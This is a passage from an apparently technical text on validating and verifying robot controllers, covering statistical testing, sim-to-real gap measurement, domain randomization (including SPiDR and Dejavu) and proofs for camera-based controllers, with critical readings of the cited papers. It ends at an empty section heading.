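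Engineers have tried to shorten such tests with reliability growth models, which use the failure rates before and after each repair to predict the rate after the latest one. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight controller that reads ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that probability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

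The argument does not hold for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli considered this irrelevant to real-time control because a flight controller's input rate is fixed and checking each answer also takes time.

Computers have since become much faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper on the same problem, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now run very long tests on emulated hardware. The main doubt is then about the test itself, such as whether the program that judges the answers is correct. For a controller, it is also about whether the simulated plant is accurate.

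Littlewood and Strigini argue that no single numerical limit applies to all systems, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Requirements have become harder to test. The protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B was allowed to fail at most once in 10⁷ demands, while a reactor proposed for Britain two decades later needed a system that fails at most once in 10⁹. Showing this at 95% confidence would take three billion demands without a failure.

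Proofs can support claims that testing cannot, because a proof is evidence that a program has no faults of a certain kind. But someone still has to judge how likely the proof and its assumptions are to be right. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

### Widening a model by a measured gap

Engineers can learn much more from each trial if they record how far the machine's motion differed from the model's prediction, as well as whether the trial passed or failed. These measurements help them estimate the model's error, and they can then use simulation to check the controller against errors of that size.

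In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the gap between simulation and hardware for a four-legged robot and for the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a shared laboratory at Georgia Tech. They modeled both as a point that moves in the direction it faces and obeys commands for speed and turning rate. In each trial, they sent the robot to a random position, gave it a random command and compared its next recorded state with the model's prediction from the same start. They recorded the four-legged robot's next state a tenth of a second later, after 100 cycles of its walking controller.

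The estimate of the gap is the largest difference in the trials, and the scenario bound for the longest stopping distance in a sample also applies to it. For the wheeled robots, 600 trials gave a gap of 0.198, and at 95% confidence, at least 99.5% of new trials would stay within it. Akella and colleagues collected 2,400 trials, and the gap from the first 600 was larger than 99.5% of the differences in the full set. They ran only 100 trials for the four-legged robot, which lowers the guaranteed share of new trials to 97% at the same confidence.

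They then widened the model by adding a random error of up to this size at every step. They tried at least ten sets of controllers on the widened model, using random layouts of obstacles and goals, until they found one for each robot that succeeded in at least 99% of layouts, at 95% confidence. The chosen controllers then ran on the real robots without further tuning. The wheeled robot completed all 40 of its random tests, with ten fixed obstacles and three moving ones, and the four-legged robot completed all ten of its tests with five fixed obstacles.

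Those successes alone cannot rule out failure rates as high as 7% and 26%. Any stronger claim depends on the widened model, and the argument for that model has gaps.

The 99.5% applies to a single step. A run could last 200 steps, and even if the bound holds, runs of that length could average one step with a larger error, or six for the four-legged robot. The percentage also applies to random positions and commands, whereas a controller steering around an obstacle may mostly visit states and issue commands that were rare in the trials.

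Random errors also add up more slowly than constant ones. If the error at each step is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1 cm, the errors partly cancel and typically total about 6 cm after 100 steps. A robot with a bent wheel might drift 1 cm to the left at every step and end up a metre off course. Each step is within the measured gap, but the widened simulation will almost never produce the whole path. A proof that uses the gap as its disturbance bound w would cover the bent wheel, because it allows the worst error at every step.

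The gap of 0.198 is also hard to interpret because it combines position error in metres and heading error in radians into one number. The wheeled robot can drive at most 7 mm in one step, so most of the gap is presumably heading error. But the widened model, as printed, lets the position jump by up to 20 cm per step. No controller could reliably avoid obstacles under such jumps, so the simulations probably treated position and heading differently in a way the paper doesn't describe.

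An earlier paper by the same team, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), compares whole runs, which avoids adding up errors. It scores each run with a number that is at least zero when the run meets the specification, such as the robot's smallest distance to an obstacle minus the required clearance. It then searches the test conditions for the lowest expected score in simulation and, separately, for the largest expected difference between simulated and real scores. If the lowest expected simulated score is 30 cm and the largest expected difference is 12 cm, the real robot's expected score is at least 18 cm under every condition in the search.

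The search limits the number of real runs by fitting a Gaussian process to the results and using it to choose each new test. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumed bound on the RKHS norm, as other Gaussian-process bounds do. It also covers only the average score under each condition, so individual runs can score worse. The gap measured for a four-legged robot differed across several environments, so a gap measured in one environment may be too small for another.

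### Correcting a large simulated evaluation

When engineers estimate a robot's success rate from a small set of real trials, they can use simulation to reduce the random error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SureSim, which uses **prediction-powered inference**, a statistical technique that corrects many easily produced predictions with a few reliable measurements.

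The engineer draws n + N test situations at random and simulates all of them, which gives scores f₁, f₂ and so on. The robot then attempts a random n of them in reality, which gives scores Y₁ to Yₙ. The estimate of the real average is

(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ,

where the first sum covers the n situations with real trials and the second covers all n + N.

Suppose the robot scores 0.70 on average over all the simulated situations. In the 60 situations that it also attempted in reality, it scored 0.68 in simulation and 0.60 on hardware. The simulator overestimated the score by 0.08 in those situations, so subtracting 0.08 from 0.70 gives a corrected estimate of 0.62. This is higher than the 0.60 from the real trials alone because those 60 situations were slightly harder than average in simulation.

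The estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is poor, because the first sum removes the simulator's bias, but a poor simulator makes that correction noisy. With very many simulations, the method is more precise than real trials alone only if the differences Yᵢ − fᵢ vary less than the real scores. If real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They had trained one controller only to put a tomato on a plate and tested how well it handled the other objects. Each trial's score was the average of five attempts with one object, so 60 trials took 300 attempts. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Without simulation, an interval that narrow would have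 taken about 80 trials, so the method reduced the hardware work by just over 25%.

For π₀, a general-purpose robot controller, simulation saved just over 20% of the physical trials when the object could start in any of four positions. The correlation was 0.59, partly because one position was harder both in simulation and in reality. When Badithela and colleagues left that position out, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved no trials. More simulations would not have helped, because even at the higher correlations the interval stopped shrinking at a width set by the variation in the 60 differences.

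The guarantee holds only if the real trials are a random sample of the simulated situations. Badithela and colleagues did not have enough real objects with matching 3D models, so they took the additional simulated objects from a separate library and removed those unlike anything in the real set. If the remaining library objects are easier to grasp than the real ones, the estimate will be too high. The correction cannot detect this because it measures the simulator's errors only on the real objects.

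*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a much larger improvement from the same technique. In three sets of 20 real trials, the grasping controller π₀.₅ had success rates between 55% and 75%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. Correction with simulation reduced the standard deviation to 2.6 points and brought all three estimates close to the 65% found in a larger real test. But simulation and reality disagreed in 19 of the 60 paired trials. With that much disagreement, 20 trials would normally leave an error of about 10 points, so chance probably explains much of the close match between the three estimates.

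For safety, the harder problem is a rare failure that the simulator does not reproduce. Suppose the robot succeeds in all 60 real trials and in every simulation. If 4% of real situations cause a failure that never occurs in simulation, the chance of 60 successes is still 8.6%. No method can therefore use this evidence to give a 95% upper bound below 4.9% on the real failure rate without an assumption about the simulator's errors.

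### Testing a new controller on an old controller's data

A machine in service produces real data, but only about the controller it is running. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses such data to decide whether a new controller may replace the current one. In its method, Dejavu, engineers train the new controller in simulation and use recordings of the current one to estimate the new controller's real cost before it controls the machine.

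The estimate uses **importance weighting**. Suppose a delivery robot can pass a pillar on the left, where it never scrapes the wall, or on the right, where it does so 10% of the time. The incumbent controller goes right in 20% of runs, and the candidate would do so in 50%. In 1,000 recorded runs, the incumbent goes right about 200 times and scrapes the wall about 20 times. Each run on the right gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, because the candidate would go right 2.5 times as often. The 20 scrapes therefore count as 50 in 1,000 runs, or 5%, which matches the candidate's actual rate of 50% × 10% = 5%.

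In a run with many decisions, the weight after step t is the product

ρₜ = Π π̃(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

taken over all steps i up to t. Here π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the incumbent's probability of choosing the recorded action aᵢ in state sᵢ, and π̃(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the candidate's. The machine's response to an action is the same whichever controller chose it, so the response probabilities cancel. The calculation therefore needs no model of the machine, and an inaccurate simulator cannot bias it.

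A candidate controller can be evaluated from recordings of the incumbent only if the incumbent sometimes takes each action the candidate might take. A controller that always brakes at the same distance provides no data about braking later. The incumbent must therefore vary its actions at random while in service. If one of the candidate's preferred actions is dangerous, the incumbent must occasionally take that action for the recordings to show the danger.

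**A test that can stop at any time.** Engineers would like to check the estimate as data arrive and stop once the candidate looks safe. With an ordinary 95% test this is invalid, because frequent checks give an unsafe candidate many chances to pass by luck. Dejavu instead keeps a running score K, which works like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and after each recorded run it becomes

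K × (1 + λ(m − Y)),

where Y is the run's weighted cost on a scale from 0 to 1, m is the cost limit on the same scale, and λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the run. Low costs raise K and high costs reduce it. If the true average cost is at or above m, K does not grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that K ever reaches 1/α to at most α.

For example, let m = 0.2, λ = 0.5 and α = 5%, so the candidate passes when K reaches 20. Each run with no cost multiplies K by 1.1, so 32 such runs in a row are enough to pass. A run with the maximum cost multiplies K by 0.6, which takes more than five cost-free runs to make up. The engineer can check K after every run, because the inequality covers all the checks together.

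Engineers can divide an allowed error probability equally among repeated tests only if they know in advance how many tests there will be, and a machine in service may receive updates indefinitely. Tangri and Calliess therefore fix a total for all future tests, 7.5% in their experiments, and assign 1/2 of it to the first test, 1/6 to the second, 1/12 to the third and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many tests are run. Another 2.5% covers the possibility that the first incumbent was already unsafe, so the probability that the machine ever runs a controller above the cost limit is at most 10%.

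Shrinking shares would soon make the tests very demanding, so when a candidate passes, Dejavu gives that candidate's share of the budget to the next test. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a safe candidate that passes has used none of the permitted error, and an unsafe one has already caused the single event that the budget limits. When a candidate fails, the next one can use the same recordings, because Dejavu sets aside part of the share for later candidates before collecting any data. The engineers must not use the recordings or the test results to train or choose the later candidates.

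Simulation quality affects how much real data the tests need. An optimistic simulator produces candidates whose real costs are close to the limit or above it. When random variation dominates, halving the gap between a candidate's true cost and the limit roughly quadruples the number of recorded runs needed. A candidate whose true cost is above the limit can pass only through an error that the error budget already allows for, however much data is collected.

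Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that had to avoid hazards on the way to a goal, and a small grid with icy squares. All three "production" environments were simulators with altered settings. For the two robots, they made the motors 10–30% stronger than in the training simulator and changed the mass and damping. Over 20 repetitions of each task, Dejavu stayed within its error budget and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR, which trains cautiously in randomised simulations and deploys without a test. A method that learned directly in production earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit. Twenty repetitions are too few to confirm the 10% figure, since even 20 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of 14%.

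A robot can also count as "safe" here while sometimes breaking the speed limit. The running robot gets a penalty of 1 for every step above the limit, with later steps counting for less. The maximum total is 100 and the allowed total is 5, so a robot that speeds about 5% of the time passes. The test bounds only the average total, so occasional runs can still have very high penalties.

The theorem assumes that no weight reaches Dejavu's cap of about 2.7, but this did not hold in the experiments. Dejavu caps the weights, and penalises candidates in training for departing from the incumbent, because weights multiply. If each of 100 steps has a weight of 1.1, the run's weight is nearly 14,000 and a single recording can dominate the estimate. The theorem needs its assumption because capping a weight lowers the estimated cost. Uncapped weights average exactly 1, but the capped weights averaged 0.98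 on the icy grid, 0.92 in the hazard task and 0.80 in the running task. If the missing fifth in the running task were spread evenly over the steps, the true cost could in the worst case exceed the estimate by 20, which is four times the limit. The actual error was probably far smaller, since the controllers did stay within the limit in the experiments, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

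The method also needs much more data than a typical hardware study. In the running task, the first candidate would need at least about 430 recorded runs of 1,000 steps to pass, even if none of them contained any speeding. Each repetition used about 9.6 million production steps, or 53 hours of operation at 50 steps a second. A fleet of delivery robots could collect that in a day, but the runs must be independent and the machines' dynamics must stay the same throughout.

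The method needs a safe incumbent controller before it can start. Tangri and Calliess certified the first controller for each robot task by running it in production 256 times. On a new physical machine, those runs would have to happen before the method could guarantee anything about the controller.

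## Hardware experiments with controllers trained in randomised simulations

Dejavu provides its guarantee only after hundreds of runs on the real machine. Many engineers want a controller that works on its first real run, so they use **domain randomization**. They train the controller in many slightly different simulators and hope that the real machine falls within the range these simulators cover.

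### The algorithm and its record

The engineer first chooses a range for each uncertain quantity, such as the friction of the floor, the robot's mass and the delay of its motors. At the start of each training run, the software draws a value from every range and sets up a simulator with those values. The controller acts in that simulator, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. Over many runs, training approaches the controller π that maximises

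E[V_ξ(π)],

where V_ξ(π) is the total reward that π earns in simulator ξ, and E is the average over the simulators drawn. The real machine affects this average only through the engineer's choice of ranges.

He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, trace the method's history. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to about 1.5 cm. In 2018, Peng and colleagues randomised mass, friction, damping and delay, and their controller pushed objects with a real robot without further training. Also in 2018, Tan and colleagues found that randomising the physics was not enough for a four-legged robot. They first had to improve their model of its motors and then randomise only what was still uncertain. Later four-legged robots learned to walk on flat ground in under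 four minutes by training thousands of simulated copies at once. In 2023, a racing drone trained in simulation, with corrections from real flights, beat human world champions.

Other tasks transfer less well. He and Xu describe a robot arm that learned to handle cloth in randomised simulations. It succeeded on hardware about 90% of the time at the easiest task, but only about 40% of the time at folding the cloth diagonally and 47% at hanging it up.

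Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in the reward one controller earns in the two. A robust controller can have a small performance gap even if the simulator is poor. But a small performance gap doesn't mean the controller works well, because a robot that falls over in both environments has a gap of zero. They recommend making the simulator as accurate as possible before randomising what remains. They note that simulators often leave out details such as batteries whose voltage drops under load and filters hidden in a motor's firmware.

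### How training exploits simulator errors

An imperfect simulator may overestimate or underestimate how well a single finished controller performs. Training compares many controllers and keeps the one with the best simulated result, so it favours errors that raise the score. Suppose that 1,000 controllers would each succeed 70% of the time on the real robot, and that the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The estimates average 70%, but the engineer keeps the controller with the highest estimate, which is likely to be about 86%.

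Training can also teach a controller to exploit the simulator's errors. The simulated car that could pass through a 30 cm post at 10 m/s cannot do so at 2 m/s, because it then moves only 20 cm in each 0.1 s step. If the reward depends on arriving quickly without a detected collision, training favours driving fast at the post and timing the approach so that the post lies between two recorded positions. A real car with this controller would hit the post every time. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that controllers can perform very well in simulation just by exploiting such errors, and that running them on a real robot can be dangerous.

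The definition of success can also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulation that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if it would not hold in a real fixture.

Domain randomization removes some opportunities for a controller to exploit simulator errors. A trick that works only at one value of friction adds little to the average reward when friction varies. But if every simulation checks for collisions only every 0.1 s, they can all miss a collision with a post, whatever the friction.

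### What a good average implies

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) bound how much less reward a controller trained in randomised simulations can earn on the real machine than the best controller for that machine. They assume that training finds the controller with the highest average reward over a finite set of equally likely simulators, and that one of these simulators matches the real machine exactly.

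Suppose some controller has a loss of at most C in every simulator. The controller with the highest average reward also has the lowest average loss, so its average loss is at most C. No loss can be negative, so its loss in any one simulator is at most MC, where M is the number of simulators. It can reach MC in one simulator if its loss in all the others is zero, and that simulator could be the one that matches the real machine.

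Chen and colleagues then show that a controller with a small C exists. It uses its memory of the run to work out how the machine behaves and adapts its commands. For runs of H steps, this gives a loss of at most the order of

D √(M³ H log(MH)),

where D limits the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The loss per step therefore shrinks as runs get longer. If the simulators differ clearly enough from one another, the total loss grows only with powers of log H.

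The first bound is useful only for very long runs. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, it is smaller than the worst possible loss only if H is greater than D²M³. With M = 100 simulators and D = 10, H must exceed 100 million steps, or 23 days at 50 steps a second.

The limit on D matters more for safety. It requires that the machine can always get from any state to any other, which is false for a robot that has broken a leg. Chen and colleagues prove that, without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H, which is the worst case. Their guarantee therefore does not cover irreversible accidents.

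A safety limit that holds on average can also fail on the real machine. Suppose an engineer allows a car to crash in 5% of runs, averaged over 20 equally likely simulators, one of which has an icy road. A controller that always crashes on the icy road and never crashes in the other 19 simulators meets this limit, but it will crash every time if the real road is icy.

*Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proposes maximising a lower bound on real performance instead of average performance. The bound covers every machine within a distance Γ of the simulators, so Γ must be known. If it isn't, the paper suggests using the largest possible distance. The bound then always holds, but it can be far too cautious because it allows for a machine that responds to commands in any way at all.

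Engineers can also fit the distribution of simulators to recordings of the real machine. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) proves that the fitted distribution converges to the machine's true parameters as the recordings accumulate. The proof again assumes that one of the possible simulators matches the machine, so it does not cover a car with a brake delay that every simulator leaves out. It also assumes that the recordings are enough to distinguish the matching simulator from the others.

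### SPiDR's bound and its substitute

In *SPiDR* (2025), As, Qu and colleagues drop the assumption that one simulator is exactly right. They give each step a cost, such as 1 if a joint bends too far, and discount later costs by a factor γ per step. The controller meets the safety limit if its expected total discounted cost on the real machine is at most d.

They first show that plain domain randomization can break this limit even if all the simulators are identical and nearly right. For example, suppose that command A leads to a state that earns reward but counts towards the limit 55% of the time in simulation, command B leads there 50% of the time, and the limit is 55%. Training selects A, which earns more reward and still meets the limit. If both probabilities are 5 percentage points higher on the real machine, A breaks the limit at 60%, while B would just have met it. Training for reward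 tends to push the controller right up to the limit, which leaves no margin for even a small error in the simulator.

To work out how much margin is needed, they prove that

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + average of [γL/(1 − γ) · D(s, a)].

Here D(s, a) is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states after command a in state s. L is the largest rate at which the expected future cost on the real machine changes with the machine's state. The second average is over the simulators, the states the controller visits in them and the commands it issues there. If γ = 0.99, L is 2 per metre and D is always 1 mm, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by up to 99 × 2 × 0.001, or about 0.2.

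SPiDR's main theorem turns this into a training rule, which adds the term in square brackets to the cost at every step, using the largest D among the simulators. If the average simulated cost, including this term, is at most d, then the real cost is also at most d.

Calculating this penalty requires data from the real machine, because D compares the simulators with that machine. The algorithm instead gives several random simulators the same state and command, and calculates the variance v(s, a) of the next states they predict, summed over the state's components. Training then uses the cost c + λv, where the engineer chooses λ.

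Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and the simulators' braking rates range from 3 to 8 m/s². If the car coasts without friction, the simulators all predict the same speed and the penalty is zero. If it brakes fully for 0.1 s, they predict speeds between 9.2 and 9.7 m/s. Braking at half strength cuts the variance to a quarter but takes twice as many steps, so the total penalty is halved. SPiDR would therefore favour braking early and gently, which is sensible when grip is uncertain. But if the real brakes respond half a second late and every simulated brake responds immediately, the variance does not reflect the delay.

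A second theorem gives conditions under which v can replace D. It assumes that the real machine's next-state probabilities are within some distance ε of the simulators' combined probabilities, and that the simulated next states always vary by at least a minimum amount. With high probability, D is then at most the sum of a multiple of v, a multiple of ε, and terms that shrink as the number of simulators grows. The algorithm computes only v. A large enough λ would also cover the other terms, but calculating it would require knowing ε and L, which both depend on the real machine.

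The theory also requires the expected cost to change gradually with the state. In both of the team's hardware experiments, the cost jumps when the robot crosses a threshold, so this assumption does not strictly hold.

### A race car and a four-legged robot

In the first experiment, a remote-controlled car drove past three obstacles to a goal. The penalty for hitting an obstacle increased with the car's speed, and there was also a penalty for leaving the arena. In the second, a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, followed commands for speed and turning. Each step carried a penalty of 1 if any joint was in the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can hit each other. The team tested each controller in five real trials on the car and ten on the Go1.

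In both experiments, plain domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on hardware. SPiDR met the limit both in simulation and on hardware. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the controllers trained with plain domain randomization often overshot the goal, while SPiDR's drove more slowly. On the Go1, the two methods earned similar rewards. The team repeated the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm and found the same difference in safety.

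A simpler remedy, training the plain method with a cost limit of zero, did not work as well. The real car's costs fell but still exceeded the original limit. Training also produced no controller that met the zero limit in simulation.

In a separate simulated test, the team trained controllers on a simple car model and tested them on one with tyre forces and a more detailed motor. Plain domain randomization remained unsafe even when the team widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. SPiDR was the only one of four methods to meet the limit, although none of its training simulators included tyre forces. Disagreement between simulators can therefore be a useful warning even when they all leave out the same effect, probably because slower driving reduces both the disagreement and the effect of the tyres.

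These results are encouraging for a method that needs little change to ordinary training, but the team used the real robots to choose λ. They started with a large value, which made the penalty about equal to the cost itself, and lowered it until the real cost was close to the limit. As and colleagues argue that the first deployment is safe if the starting value is large enough. An engineer has to judge how large that is, and the hardware trials did not test a rule for deciding this in advance.

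As with Dejavu, the limit applies only to the average total cost. SPiDR's controllers completed all their Go1 trials without falling, but ten such trials of one controller cannot rule out a fall rate as high as 26%.

### An octorotor in the wind

*Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2024) measured how far an eight-rotor drone strayed from its route in real and simulated flights. A conventional controller flew the drone, and a learned controller adjusted the drone's target velocity by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction every half second to counteract the wind. During training, the researchers randomised the wind's strength and direction and the direction of flight, and added noise to the measurements.

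They flew four E-shaped routes and one longer route at Fort Devens in Massachusetts. They then simulated the same routes with wind estimated from how the real drone drifted while holding only its altitude. The figures for the E-shaped routes are averages over flights.

| Route | Average deviation | Largest deviation | Time more than 2 m off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-shaped, real | 1.18 m | 4.62 m | 15.9% |
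| E-shaped, simulated | 0.49 m | 2.00 m | 0% |
| Longer, real | 1.29 m | 4.99 m | 20.7% |
| Longer, simulated | 0.54 m | 2.04 m | 0.2% |

The real drone's average deviation was about 2.4 times the simulated one. Whether this is safe depends on the width of the corridor. The real flights spent much of their time outside the 2 m limit used in simulation. Coursey and colleagues point out that every flight stayed within 5 m, which may be enough for some uses, but on the longer route the drone came within 1.3 cm of the 5 m limit.

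To find the cause, they compared the distributions of each measurement in the real and simulated flights. The drone's heading differed greatly, because in simulation it always aimed to face the same way, while the real autopilot turned it towards each new waypoint. They also trained neural networks on the simulated flights and applied them to the real ones. The networks' errors were largest when the real drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated one.

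The heading is a plausible cause of the extra deviation, but they did not test this by flying the drone with a fixed heading. The real autopilot also used different low-level control software, and the real wind may have varied in ways that the simulated wind did not. They credit domain randomization with helping the transfer, but they did not fly a controller trained without it, so we cannot tell from the flights how much it helped.

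### Typical performance and guarantees

Simulation-trained controllers have worked on walking robots, robot hands and racing drones, which is good evidence that the method can produce capable machines. The published results are much weaker evidence of how often it will succeed on a new machine. He and Xu graded one main claim from each of 185 papers on robot learning, including work on transfer between tasks and between robots. In 145 papers, the experiment isolated the effect of what the researchers transferred, but only 15 of these also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition.

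More trials of this kind would give a better estimate of typical performance. To support SPiDR's guarantee, engineers would also need a justified limit on the difference between the simulators and the real machine, including effects that every simulator leaves out. They cannot get this limit by measuring how much the simulators disagree. The octorotor's simulators, for example, all aimed for the same fixed heading, so comparing them would not have revealed that the real autopilot turned the drone at each waypoint.

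## Controllers that see through learned perception

Most of the controllers described so far receive numbers such as a position or a speed, and a proof can allow for the largest error in each number. Many machines instead use a neural network to estimate those numbers from camera images. A proof that a car with this kind of controller will stop in time has to cover every image the camera could produce when an obstacle is, for example, 20 m away. No equation gives the set of these images, because each image also depends on the sun, the rain, the dirt on the lens and everything else in view.

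The verifier can't consider every possible image either. Even a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels has 128 brightness values, and splitting each into just two ranges gives 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) cases, nearly all of which look like noise.

Engineers therefore replace the camera and the scene with a stand-in they can analyse. They usually collect images, fit the stand-in to them, and prove a result about the closed loop that contains it. For the result to hold on the real machine, the images must represent the real scene and the stand-in must cover what the images show.

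### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a small aircraft that steers itself along a runway at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a simple formula sets the steering angle. For training images, the team used the flight simulator X-Plane 11 to render 10,000 views of a 200 m stretch of one runway, then shrank them to 8 × 16 pixels.

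They then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator and a discriminator. The generator produces an image from the aircraft's state and two random numbers, called latent variables. These account for image details that the state doesn't determine, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from training images, while the generator learns to make this harder. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs, which existing verifiers can handle.

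The verifier divided the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, it calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any latent values could produce, then determined which cells the aircraft could reach next. The aircraft provably stays on the runway from every cell except some near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where the analysis was inconclusive. If the initial heading error is below 10°, every reachable state is near the centreline after 16 seconds.

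This result is proved only for images the generator can produce. To estimate how well those match the rendered images, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce, then scored generators by the share of training images within a chosen distance. An exact match is unlikely, so the proof does not strictly cover even the training images. Applying the result to the real runway also requires assuming that X-Plane's images represent it. The team left other weather and times of day to future work.

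A generator with less variety makes the proof easier, so a successful proof is not evidence that the generator is good. One generator the team trained produced only views between the centreline dashes, and a proof based on it would not have accounted for the dashes. The team detected this problem using their score and chose another generator. After seeing their first verification results, they also narrowed the latent range from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced distorted images near the ends. Narrowing the range was reasonable because the score barely changed, but it could also remove realistic images that the controller misreads.

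### Emergency braking with an adjustable sun

A range of latent values in a GAN has no clear physical meaning, so an engineer cannot tell which lighting or weather a proof over that range covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) built an image generator whose latent variables are physical quantities. In their colour version of an emergency-braking benchmark, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, between 0° and 90°. The proof allows the height to change to any value in that range at every step, so it covers more variation than occurs in a real day.

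In the benchmark, a car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. It starts up to 60 m away, moving at up to 30 m/s. A network estimates the distance from 32 × 32 pixel images, and a learned controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. A grid divides the starting states into 10,000 cells. In 2025, Cai, Fan and Bak used a greyscale GAN as the stand-in and left 3,868 cells undecided.

The new procedure first simulates thousands of random cases per cell and marks the cell unsafe if any ends in a collision. For the remaining cells, it computes reachable sets forwards from the start, splitting cells into smaller pieces where necessary. It also works backwards from collisions to find the states that could lead to them. If the forward set at some step contains none of those states, the cell is safe. This backward analysis verified more than half of the safe cells.

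| Stand-in | Verified by | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The procedure had not yet reached 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided colour cells.

Most of the unsafe cells result from the car's limited braking, not from the camera. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 m/s², so no controller could stop it in time from about 32% of the starting states. The greyscale result therefore shows that this controller stops the car in nearly every case where stopping is possible, provided it receives the GAN's images.

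Those images are not very faithful. The greyscale GAN scored 0.449 for structural similarity to new frames from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and the colour generator scored 0.823, where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison may be unfair to the GAN, because its training images are unpublished and could show different scenes. But even the colour generator's typical pixel error was 12% of the full brightness range, so the proof that relies on it, like the taxiing proof, does not strictly cover the simulator's own frames.

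The colour proof also applies to a modified controller. The original estimates distance with an attention network, which current verifiers handle slowly. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network that has an average error of 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for an attention network of the original size.

The closed-loop proof covers the stand-in, apart from possible rounding errors in the verifier, but the stand-in's match to CARLA's frames was only measured. All the colour training frames came from one simulated town. Nobody has tested how closely CARLA matches a real street for this benchmark.

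### Calculating the image from geometry

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) derived the camera model in *NNLander-VeriF* from geometry instead of fitting one to images. They modelled an aircraft landing on a runway represented by two parallel lines, 40 m apart and 3 km long. For an ideal pinhole camera, geometry determines where the ends of each line appear in the image. A pixel turns on if a line crosses one of its four edges.

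Two segments cross if each one's endpoints are on opposite sides of the other, which a program can check by comparing the signs of a few expressions. Santa Cruz and Shoukry chose coordinates that make these expressions linear. Two non-zero numbers a and b have the same sign if and only if |a + b| = |a| + |b|. A neural network can calculate absolute values exactly, because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). They could therefore write the camera as a network with weights set by hand and attach it to the controller. For two lines in an image of 16 × 16 pixels, this network needs nearly 35,000 neurons.

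The relation between state and image is exact here, but only for a scene that contains nothing except two lines. The model has no shadows, worn paint or rain, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the lack of image noise as a limitation. To use the proof on a real aircraft, an engineer would need another program to extract the two lines from each photograph, and would have to show that it works in every kind of light.

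The computation is also heavy for such small images. Checking the network took an average of 76 seconds per region, and the grid has 4,096 regions. The safety check covered 20 steps, or two seconds of flight.

### Error statistics in place of images

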